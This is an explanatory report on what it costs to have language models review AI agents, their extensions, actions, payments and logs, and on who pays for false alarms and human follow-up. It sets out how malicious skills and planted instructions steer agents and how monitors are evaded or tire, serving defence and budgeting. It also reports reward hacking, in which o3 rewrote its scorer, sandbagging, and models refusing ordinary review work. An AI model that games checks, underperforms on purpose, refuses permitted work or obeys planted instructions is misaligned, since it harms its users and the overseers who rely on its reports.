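# Who pays when AI systems review AI agents

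## What does an AI reviewer of agents do, and what has to be paid for?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction from a person. There are now too many agents for people to check their work by hand, and several technology companies use other language models to check it. These AI reviews may examine an add-on that an agent wants to install, an action, a payment, or a log of what the agent did. Each review costs money and takes time, and different people can end up paying for it.

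Suppose a shop owner who sells printed clothing online asks an agent to convert the shop's product photographs to a smaller format, delete the old files, and order fifty plain T-shirts from a supplier. The agent cannot convert images, so it searches a public catalogue for a package that can, and installs it. It runs the package's script on the photo folder and deletes the originals. Then it opens the supplier's website, adds the T-shirts to the basket and pays.

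A reviewing model could have intervened before the catalogue offered the package. ClawHub, the catalogue for an agent called OpenClaw, already has a language model read the skills that people publish there, according to OpenClaw's announcement. It is reasonable to worry about an image converter, because *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Cato CTRL built a harmless-looking "GIF Creator" that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

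The next chance to review an action comes just before it runs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules settle some actions at once, and reading files or making ordinary edits in the working folder needs no review. Most other actions go to a second model, the classifier. Running the conversion script and deleting the originals are both shell commands, so they would go to the classifier. By default, it blocks actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, though the user can clear the block with a message that names the action and its specifics. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because hostile text in them could sway the verdict.

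In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model compares each step the agent proposes with the user's goal and can veto it, and the agent tries to stop and ask the user before a purchase (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). On the seller's side, the payments company Stripe scores each payment on its checkout page for how likely it is that a malicious bot made it (Bakouch, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*). Such a score need not come from a language model. Intent is harder to judge, because a payment can be technically authorized and still not reflect what the user wanted, as Mastercard points out. For example, an agent could use a valid card to order five hundred shirts the user didn't want. Mastercard and Google have therefore designed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized, which a reviewer could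 compare with the order.

Last, a model can read the logs after the agent has finished. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts a team. It also reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. A review within half an hour might be soon enough to cancel the T-shirts, but it would be too late to save the photographs unless the owner kept a backup.

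### Extensions and the people around them

The package in the example is an extension, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. It could be a skill, which is a folder of written instructions that may also hold scripts and reference files. It could also be a plugin, which is made for a particular agent product, or an MCP server, which is a program that offers agents tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

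A registry is a public catalogue from which agents or their users install extensions. The publisher is the person or firm that put the image converter there. The platform is the company or project that runs the registry, the agent product, or the model behind that product, and one company may run all three. The deployer is the person or business that runs an agent for its own purposes, in this case the shop owner.

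Most research on reviewing extensions is about skills, which are awkward to review because of how they are built. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, has a few lines of metadata followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The agent loads the metadata first, fetches the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the skill's scripts only if it needs them. Those scripts run with the agent's own permissions, whereas a browser confines its extensions to a sandbox with limited access to the rest of the machine. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap", in which a user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

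### Why the reviewer is a language model

Software security already has automatic scanners that are cheap to run. A signature scanner compares a file with a library of known malicious code. A static analyser traces where data enters and leaves a program, without running the program. Both need code to analyse, but a skill can also cause harm through instructions written in English.

Suppose the image converter's instructions tell the agent to open a web page of "recommended settings" and run whatever commands it finds there. The scripts in the folder could contain nothing malicious. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives this kind of instruction as an example of behaviour that a skill's code does not contain, and adds that some people write such skills in good faith. Instructions like these can also trick human users. VirusTotal (2026), the malware-scanning service that supplies ClawHub's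 reviewing model, notes that many skills come with "setup" steps of a kind users have learned to trust, such as pasting a line into a terminal or downloading and running a program.

The text and the code are often harmful only in combination. A script that uploads product photographs can also steal passwords if the instructions point it at a different folder. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) bases its whole method on this interaction. *Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar problem with chains of steps. A skill reads a file, re-encodes it and sends it over the network, and a scanner that checks one capability at a time flags none of the three steps.

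*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 labelled skills, 78 of them malicious. Conventional tools missed between 89% and 100% of attacks written into the instructions, such as hijacking the agent or planting false entries in its memory. A language model that read the whole package caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones.

Their scoring method gives an idea of what such a reviewer produces. The model marks each skill from 0 to 3 on five counts: how easily free text can steer it (S), how sensitive its data is (D), how hard its actions are to undo (U), how far harm would spread (H), and how much more dangerous it becomes when combined with other skills (C). The risk score is then

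(2S + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2H + 2C) / 2.7

which runs from 0 to 10. One worked example is an invented inbox cleaner whose instructions amount to a single sentence: search the user's mailbox and delete the messages that match the request. It gets marks of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which makes 19.5 / 2.7, or about 7.2, a "high" risk. Nothing in that sentence is code. The weights are the researchers' own choice, not something they fitted to data, so the score is better for ranking skills than for measuring danger.

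The perfect result on the 100 skills deserves some caution, because only nine of them were memory-poisoning attacks, and zero false alarms among 22 harmless skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. Detection also ranged from 35% to 95% across four reviewing models. *From Instructions to Exploits* objects to the approach in general because a verdict that depends on a model's reading of a text can change when the model does. Most designs therefore still include code analysis. When Unit 42 sorted careless skills from hostile ones, fixed rules settled about two-thirds of the cases at almost no cost, and a language model handled the rest.

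### Why people cannot do it alone

A person can review a skill by reading its instructions, but this is slow. Liu and colleagues took two person-months to label 500 skills by hand. At that pace, one person would need about fourteen years to label all 42,447 skills they had collected. Registry staff could surely work faster than researchers building a reference set, but even at ten times the speed, one person would need seventeen months, and many of the skills would have changed by then.

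When people review an agent's actions, the problem is inattention more than reading speed. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, as people stopped looking closely at what they approved. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention.

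In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic sells the classifier, so it has an interest in the result, and testers with nothing at stake may click faster than an engineer guarding a live database. Those caveats are less likely to explain why the testers' catch rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People look harder when decisions are rare and presented as a whole, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

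Payments between machines may be too small and too fast for a person to review. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, expects agents to buy services from one another in "very high volumes, very small values" and with almost no delay. Mastercard has a commercial interest in that forecast, but if a payment is worth a fraction of a cent, having a person check it costs more than the payment.

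### What the money buys

The most visible cost is computing. Model makers charge by the token, a unit of text of about three-quarters of an English word, and a reviewer uses tokens for everything it reads and writes. To review a skill, it has to read the instructions and scripts together. To review an action, Claude Code's classifier reads part of the session's transcript along with the pending command, so it rereads much of the same text over a long session. Anthropic absorbs the cost of these tokens on some plans and counts them towards the customer's usage on others. The cost also depends on the choice of model. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro made a scanner called *SkillSecurer* (2026) much cheaper to run, but Sonnet remained the better reviewer.

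A check before an action also makes the agent wait. In Claude Code, each check adds a round trip to the reviewing model, mostly on shell commands and network operations. Chrome shortens the wait for one of its checks by scanning pages for hostile instructions while the main model decides its next step. A mistaken block delays the agent more than a slow verdict does, because the agent must find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval. The reviewing model still saves time compared with a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that stretches of work between interruptions are nine times as long as under the previous default.

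Human follow-up is the work people do on whatever the reviewer flags, and it is easy to leave out of a budget. SkillSecurer, running on Sonnet, raised 87 flags on 130 skills that were probably harmless, and its developers checked the findings by hand. Many concerned choices that looked risky in isolation but made sense given the skill's intended use. After a much larger automatic pass, over 49,943 skills, Unit 42 judged that 5.0% warranted mandatory security review and another 16.8% a lighter review in context. At the hand-labelling pace of Liu and colleagues, one person would need more than three and a half years to review those nearly 11,000 skills.

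An AI reviewer needs upkeep because its verdicts can become outdated when a publisher updates a skill or a platform changes the judging model. SkillVetBench's public leaderboard repeats its evaluation in both cases. The reviewer also needs updating because attackers adapt. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the Claude Code classifier at Anthropic's request. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Google continuously runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

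### Who could pay

Platforms can run the reviews and pay for them as part of the cost of running a registry or an agent product. Publishers and developers can pay an auditor or the registry to examine an extension before anyone installs it. Users and merchants can pay through token usage, a subscription or a fee on each transaction. A shared public body, such as a government institute or a foundation with several funders, can review an extension once and publish the result for everyone. Insurers can fund reviews, or require them of the businesses they cover, to reduce the claims they expect to pay.

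## What does an AI review cost once false alarms and human follow-up are counted?

The easiest part of a review to price is the tokens. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what it costs to have a language model watch an agent through one task. In plain notation it is

cost = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price × samples)

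"Tokens read" covers everything the reviewer reads, totaled over every point in the task where it gives a verdict. "Tokens written" covers the verdicts and the short reasoning with them. "Samples" is the number of times the reviewer scores the same point. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores from each model they ran themselves, which smooths out chance variation. The number of samples multiplies only the second half of the formula, because a model can read a text once and answer five times. Some providers return only one answer per request, so their customers would have to pay for five readings to get five scores.

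Most of the cost of an AI review comes from the text the reviewer reads. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's public price list, prices output tokens at five times the rate of input tokens, and OpenAI uses the same ratio for its main models. At that ratio, a reviewer that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 still spends 80% of its budget on input.

### How much the reviewer reads, and how often

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 500 tokens to its log. A reviewer that reads each step once, on its own, reads 50,000 tokens. A reviewer that goes back over the whole history at every step reads 500 tokens the first time, 1,000 the second time and 50,000 the last time, which comes to

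500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens

or about fifty times as much. The gap widens as tasks get longer. Over 200 steps, the reviewer that reads each step once has twice as much to read as before, while the one that rereads everything has four times as much. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model at $0.10 per million input tokens, the 100-step task costs half a cent to read once and about 25 cents to reread at every step.

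Rereading an agent's whole history can improve detection. Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 transcripts around two attacks. In a split-up goal, a user breaks a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. In a planted instruction, hostile text reaches the agent inside an email or another tool result. The team compared reviewers that flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. Google's Gemma 4 caught 78% of split-up goals and 82% of planted instructions when it saw only the agent's current message. It caught 94% and 99.7% when it read the whole history and judged the agent's latest action.

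Extra reading doesn't help by itself, though. Another version of the reviewer also read the whole history, but it judged what the requests added up to instead of what the agent did. It did little better than chance on planted instructions, and it gave the top score to so many harmless transcripts that no setting could bring its false alarm rate below 63%. Changing the reviewer's instructions, which costs nothing, mattered more here than having it read much more. Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' side of these transcripts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real agents.

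A reviewer can also check less often. Rereading the history at every tenth step takes 275,000 tokens in the example, about a ninth of the full amount, but the reviewer may then catch the harm too late to prevent it. In each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful commitment and the point where it carried out the goal. The median stretch was two messages for planted instructions, so a reviewer that checks every ten steps will usually be too late to stop the agent. For split-up goals, the median was ten messages, or perhaps three or four steps.

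Caching cuts the bill without this delay. The provider stores text that the model has recently processed and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. On Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges 25% extra to store a token and a tenth of the normal price to read it again. In the 100-step example, storing the 50,000 new tokens costs 0.6 cents and rereading 2,475,000 stored ones costs 2.5 cents, so the total falls from 25 cents to about 3. The standard cache lasts five minutes, so it helps a busy agent more than one that waits an hour for its user. Even with caching, the bill grows with the square of the task's length.

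### What a registry would pay at list prices

The same formula gives a rough price for scanning extensions. For example, a registry might hold 50,000 extensions, each with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and the reviewer might write 500 tokens about each one. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, has a list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At that price, scanning one extension costs $0.0125, scanning the whole registry costs $625, and doing so daily costs about $228,000 a year. Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna do the same work for a tenth of that.

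| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One scan | 50,000 extensions, once | Full rescan every day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00125 | $62.50 | about $23,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.0125 | $625 | about $228,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.025 | $1,250 | about $456,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.05 | $2,500 | about $913,000 |
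| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.10 | $5,000 | about $1.8 million |

The choice of model changes the bill by a factor of 80, a larger effect than most other decisions a registry can make. Real extensions vary in size, which also affects the bill, because on Haiku 5.5 the price per token rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

Few registries would need to rescan everything every day. If one extension in fifty changes each day, the registry has 1,000 daily scans to run and could run them all on Fable 5.2 for $36,500 a year, which is not much more than the cost of scanning everything daily with the cheapest model. A full rescan makes sense when the registry switches to a better reviewer or learns of a new type of attack.

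Scans that can wait are cheaper still. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process in batches. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. Checks on actions that are about to run can't use these discounts, because the agent has to wait for the result before it can continue.

The difference has a physical cause. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured the energy a small language model used on an Nvidia B300, a current data-centre chip. Serving one user took 994 millijoules per token. Serving sixteen at once took 347, but each user waited about three times as long for each token. They work for Exstill, a start-up designing a chip for small models that must answer fast, so they have a reason to stress the problem, though the measurements are of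 Nvidia's hardware.

### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence of reviewers in which a cheap one sees everything and passes only doubtful cases to a costlier one. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, where a cheap first layer threw out most of the candidates. The average cost per item is

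cost of the first reviewer + (share passed on × cost of the second reviewer)

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on computing overhead and false alarms, but they come from screening conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not from reviewing agents. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check the user's prompts and another to check the model's replies. Together, the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

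In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that read prompt and reply together, which was harder to fool but used 50% more computing. They then put a model about a third of its size in front of it and passed on roughly a tenth of the traffic. This cut computing by a factor of 5.4, though much of the saving came from a newer and better optimised second classifier, which alone gave a threefold reduction. The small model now accounted for about 77% of the computing, as the formula predicts. If the second classifier uses one unit per exchange it reads, the small model uses a third of a unit on every exchange, and the second classifier adds an average of a tenth of a unit because it reads only a tenth of them.

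Cunningham and colleagues used a probe to reduce the computing needed for review. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes each token, and uses it to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. They estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further review, and the whole system needed 3.5% of the computing of the original pair of classifiers.

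The reviewer's cost works out at under 1% of the cost of running the model, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1%. Refusals fell to 0.05% of traffic. Hired testers found fewer serious holes per thousand attempts in this cheaper reviewer than in any earlier version.

Not everyone can buy review at that price. A probe needs the main model's internal numbers, which only the company running the model can see, so a business that rents the model over the internet can't use one. A registry scanning an extension before anyone installs it has no running agent to probe, so it has to pay for a model to read the text from scratch.

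Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems, faced this second situation. Its reviewer, BewAIre, was built to look for malicious code in pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes how the company extended it to whole packages. A cheap model reads each item and flags anything suspicious. If it flags nothing, the review ends there. Otherwise, a stronger model investigates with tools, and can look up the author's history or check the other software that the code relies on. On 690 test changes, adding the stronger model raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. The one remaining error must have been a missed attack.

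Packages were harder because many were too long for the investigator to process at once. Datadog tried splitting them into pieces, but got the best results by giving the investigator a map of the package, with file names, sizes and the location of each function, and letting it choose which files to open. This ended the errors caused by oversized packages and used far fewer tokens.

Doutre and colleagues estimated costs from the sizes of the 10,000 most popular packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They assumed that the cheap model would clear 95% of packages. For a median package of 5,000 tokens, the first reading costs 1.6 cents and an investigation costs 17 cents:

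1.6 + (0.05 × 17) = about 2.5 cents per package

At the 90th percentile, a package has 87,000 tokens, and the same calculation gives 7.2 cents. Seventeen times as much text therefore costs about three times as much to review. Investigating every median package would cost more than seven times as much as the cascade. The 2.5-cent estimate is a useful check on the registry illustration because it equals the price of a single scan by Sonnet 5.5. Datadog's figure depends on model prices at the time, and the company calls costs predictable for 95% of packages, which excludes the largest.

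BewAIre also saves money by not reviewing the same code twice. It stores each verdict under a fingerprint of the package's contents, and when a new version comes out it can read only the code that changed. It caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. When it reviews new releases from public registries, Datadog's security researchers check by hand every package it flags. The 2.5 cents covers the models but none of the researchers' time. In May, BewAIre detected a malicious update to a package called node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog published the finding to customers less than 50 minutes later.

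A cascade saves money but can miss harmful items, because no one rechecks what the first reviewer clears. If the first reviewer catches 97% of harmful items and the second recognises 98% of those, the cascade catches 95%. Datadog therefore tuned its cheap model to flag items more readily and added a fixed lookup list for one kind of deception the model kept missing. Attackers can evade every kind of scanner, so some risk remains however much a reviewer costs.

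### How many of the flags are wrong

An AI reviewer that catches most harmful items is still not good enough if it also flags many harmless ones. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI reviewers on agent transcripts from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents and recently spent roughly $400,000 on model use in a single investigation. The transcripts record agents working on METR's test tasks, and human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson asked GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the same cases. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to judge the transcripts.

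With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest reviewing models found nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one reward hacking transcript, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and all the reviewing models flagged it. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to underperform before editing the instruction out of the record, so natural cases may be easier or harder to spot.

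The effect of a 5% false alarm rate depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Harmful actions flagged: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- Harmful actions missed: 50
- Harmless actions flagged: 5% of 999,000 = 49,950

Only one flag in 54 identifies a real problem. If each flag takes someone five minutes to check at $60 an hour, or $5, following up on the 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones costs $254,500. The tokens cost $5,000 at half a cent per review. Human follow-up is therefore 98% of the total cost, and a registry or company that budgeted only for the model would underestimate the total by a factor of about fifty.

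Each harmful action caught costs $273 in this example, which is worth paying to stop an agent from wiping a customer database but not to stop it from ordering one unwanted T-shirt. The human follow-up also takes more than 4,200 working hours, or about a year of work for two people.

The false alarm rate controls most of this bill. The table keeps detection at 95% and changes nothing else.

| False alarm rate | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real | Cost of human follow-up |
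|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% | $254,500 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% | $54,700 |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16% | $29,725 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% | about $7,250 |

Making the tokens free would save $5,000, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save almost $200,000, so spending more on models to reduce false alarms often saves money overall. Suppose a second AI reviewer checks all 50,900 flags at 17 cents each, the cost of a Datadog investigation of a median package. This adds about $8,700. If the reviewer clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 98% of the true ones, roughly 3,400 flags are left for people. The total cost falls from $259,500 to about $31,000, but the system misses 19 more harmful actions. Both percentages are assumptions. Datadog's investigator did better on the 690 test changes, clearing all 17 false alarms, but 17 is a small sample for planning a budget.

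An AI reviewer gives each item a score, and whoever runs it picks the score at which to raise a flag. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Hall and Thompson worry about this trade-off. They don't think the models they tested are feasible for work where catching nearly every case is essential, but they find them extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is on average.

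Some arithmetic shows why estimating is easier. If the error rates are known, one can correct for them without deciding which flags are real:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the reviewer flags 5.09% of actions, and (5.09 − 5) / (95 − 5) gives the correct answer, 0.1%. The only human follow-up needed is the work of measuring the error rates. This method works best for fairly common behaviour. If 10% of logs contain misbehaviour and the analyst thinks the false alarm rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, the estimate is 10.1%, which hardly matters. If only 0.1% of logs contain misbehaviour, the same mistake more than doubles the estimate. People therefore need to do a lot of careful labelling even to estimate how common very rare harms are.

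Test results can hide the problem because tests usually include many harmful examples. Pramod and colleagues point out that the share of flags that are correct depends on how common harm is, so it is far higher on a benchmark than in a real deployment. They prefer to start from the number of flags people have time to check, set the false alarm rate to fit, and then measure how much harm the reviewer catches.

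They also found a source of false alarms that would remain even if agents behaved better. In some of their transcripts, the agent refuses a harmful request as soon as acting on it would do harm. Most of the reviewing models flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts, even when told to judge the agent's actions. A platform that trains its agents to refuse more often could therefore lengthen the queue for its human reviewers, at least if many users make harmful requests.

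People may not agree on which alarms are false. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard cases, and had a language model label them in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The reviewers' overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for real ones, but the result fits a common experience in offices, where one team installs new packages routinely and another requires sign-off. A company has to decide which actions count as safe before it can measure a false alarm rate, and that takes staff time too.

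### The people who follow up

An outside estimate from the consultancy McKinsey supports the claim that people cost more than tokens. *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of an AI agent doing customer service in a bank, while tokens often make up only 20 to 25%. McKinsey drew the estimate from its work with clients, and it sells advice on the subject.

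The share is lower than the 98% in the worked example, but McKinsey's token costs include the agent's own work, while the example counts only the reviewer's tokens. The two shares would match if the agent used six to nine cents' worth of tokens per action, which is plausible. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on a new customer, while people in the example review about 5% of actions.

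Oversight can be the largest cost and still be worth paying for. McKinsey estimates that opening an account costs about $10 to $30 in total with agents and human overseers, down from $50 to $150. The split between token and oversight costs will differ for other work, since writing code uses many more tokens than answering a bank customer, and routine tasks with few legal requirements need fewer human checks. McKinsey advises companies to focus less on token prices and more on redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person. This advice is consistent with the table of false alarm rates.

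Both calculations assume that $5 buys the same quality of attention every time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the system's output, approve by reflex and eventually lose interest. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, and the follow-up bill would look the same throughout.

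Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's code all day writes less code, and may eventually become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. If companies train future agents on these approvals, the agents could also learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve without careful checking.

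One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own accounts. The claim that attention drops within a session has stronger support than the claim that skills fade over years, because Anthropic measured such a drop in its experiment with swapped commands.

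Turan simulated how such tiredness could affect a reviewer working through a queue of flags. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 items, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further item, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions, because the reviewer was less tired when checking the dangerous ones. Turan chose the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. Any curve that falls steeply enough would produce this result, so the simulation shows that more escalation can reduce safety but not how often it does.

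In the worked example, one flag in every 54 is a real problem, so a fresh reviewer would on average meet the first one at about the 54th item, where reliability on the same curve is 42%. The AI reviewer's 950 correct flags would then stop far fewer than 950 harmful actions, and the real cost of stopping each one would be well above $273. A second AI reviewer that removes most false alarms would help because people would have less to check and would meet real problems more often.

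Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep overseers alert, most of which take up working hours. Companies can require breaks, rotate people between tasks, or split long sessions into shifts. They can have staff do some of the underlying work without AI to keep their skills up. They can also group related actions so that a person judges a finished piece of work instead of each step, which may save time. If each sitting stopped at 25 flags, where Turan's simulated reviewer begins to tire, the 50,900 flags in the example would take 2,036 sittings.

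Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether overseers notice them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. A company that added one planted error for every fifty flags would have about 1,000 more items to check. At $5 each, these checks would cost roughly $5,000, as much as the AI reviewer's tokens for the full million actions.

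## Is the amount to review growing faster than reviewing gets cheaper?

The cost of AI review changes from year to year because agents do more and models get cheaper. Three quantities determine how spending on tokens changes:

growth in spending = growth in items × growth in tokens per review ÷ fall in price per token

An item is one extension, action or payment that a model reviews, and each term is the multiple by which a quantity changes over the same period. Suppose a company spends $5,000 a year on tokens to review its agents' actions. The next year, its agents take 4.6 times as many actions and tokens cost a third as much. If the model reads the same amount of text per review, the company spends $5,000 × 4.6 / 3, or about $7,700, which is roughly 50% more. If the model also reads twice as much text per review, the company spends about $15,300.

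The formula is true by definition, so any disagreement is about the numbers that go into it. Extensions, actions and payments each have their own growth rate, and people have measured some of these rates much better than others.

### How many extensions there are

ClawHub grew quickly in its first months. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 of its skills in early 2026. The registry grew 2.4-fold in three weeks, from 5,705 skills on February 7 to 13,729 on February 28. The highest figure, more than 52,700, comes from undated promotional text on hunted.space and counts plugins as well as skills. About 4,000 of the listings at the end of February looked like spam from bulk or automated accounts, but a registry has to review spam too, because someone could install it.

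Other counts are hard to compare with these. Liu and colleagues gathered their 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces that collect skills from public code repositories. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted public MCP servers and the tools each offers.

| Date | What the figure counts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Skills on two marketplaces, including duplicates | 42,447 |
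| Early 2026 | ClawHub skills in Koi's audit | 2,857 |
| February 7, 2026 | ClawHub skills | 5,705 |
| February 28, 2026 | ClawHub skills | 13,729 |
| February 2026 | Public MCP servers | 19,388 |
| February 2026 | Tools on those servers | about 177,000 |
| Undated | ClawHub skills and plugins | more than 52,700 |

Only the ClawHub rows show growth over time, and the last of them uses a different definition. Stein's own series rises 36-fold, from about 4,900 tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. A server offers about nine tools on average, and a reviewer would probably review them together, so the number of servers is a better guide to the number of reviews. None of these counts includes skills that people keep in their own code repositories. A dataset of skill files from GitHub is named *skills 2m*, which suggests it holds about two million, and no registry checks a file that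 a user copies directly from GitHub.

AI agents now help write the extensions that other agents install. Stein checked the first month of each new server's history for traces of AI coding agents and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Programmers' time therefore limits the supply of extensions less than it used to.

Many extensions share code, which reduces the amount to review. Liu and colleagues filtered 54,980 scripts down to 3,574, and about 35,000 of the scripts they removed were copies of scripts in other skills. A registry that stores its verdicts, as Datadog does, needs to review such a script only once, though it still has to review each skill's instructions.

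The largest ClawHub count is close to the 50,000 extensions in the earlier price table, so scanning the whole registry once would still be cheap.

### New extensions and old ones

A registry reviews an extension when it arrives and again when its publisher changes it. It may also rescan extensions that haven't changed. The number of reviews in a month is

new extensions + (share updated × catalogue size) + (share rescanned × catalogue size)

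Suppose a registry has 10,000 extensions and gains 1,000 a month. Each month, publishers update 10% of the catalogue and the registry rescans another 25%. The registry therefore runs 4,500 reviews a month, made up of 1,000 new extensions, 1,000 updates and 2,500 rescans. Forty months later, the catalogue has 50,000 extensions and the registry runs 1,000 + 5,000 + 12,500 = 18,500 reviews a month. The number of monthly reviews has roughly quadrupled, even though publishers still add 1,000 extensions a month.

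Each extension needs only one initial review, so the cost of those reviews depends on how many new extensions arrive. Updates and rescans recur, so their cost depends on how many extensions are in the catalogue and keeps rising as long as the catalogue grows. A registry can slow this by removing abandoned extensions. When Liu and colleagues tried to fetch the skills they had found, 17% came from repositories that no longer existed.

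The number of reviews of actions and payments depends on how much people use their agents. A skill that a million agents run every day needs one review as an extension, but its actions could need millions of reviews a day. If people use their agents less, the bill for those reviews falls, but a registry still has to rescan extensions that hardly anyone installs. A company may also need to rescan its stored logs if it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour and wants to know whether its agents have already done it.

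### How many actions agents take

Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how quickly agents' activity could grow. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate measures what the chips could do, but some of the capacity may sit idle, and some may go to larger models that take fewer actions for the same amount of computing.

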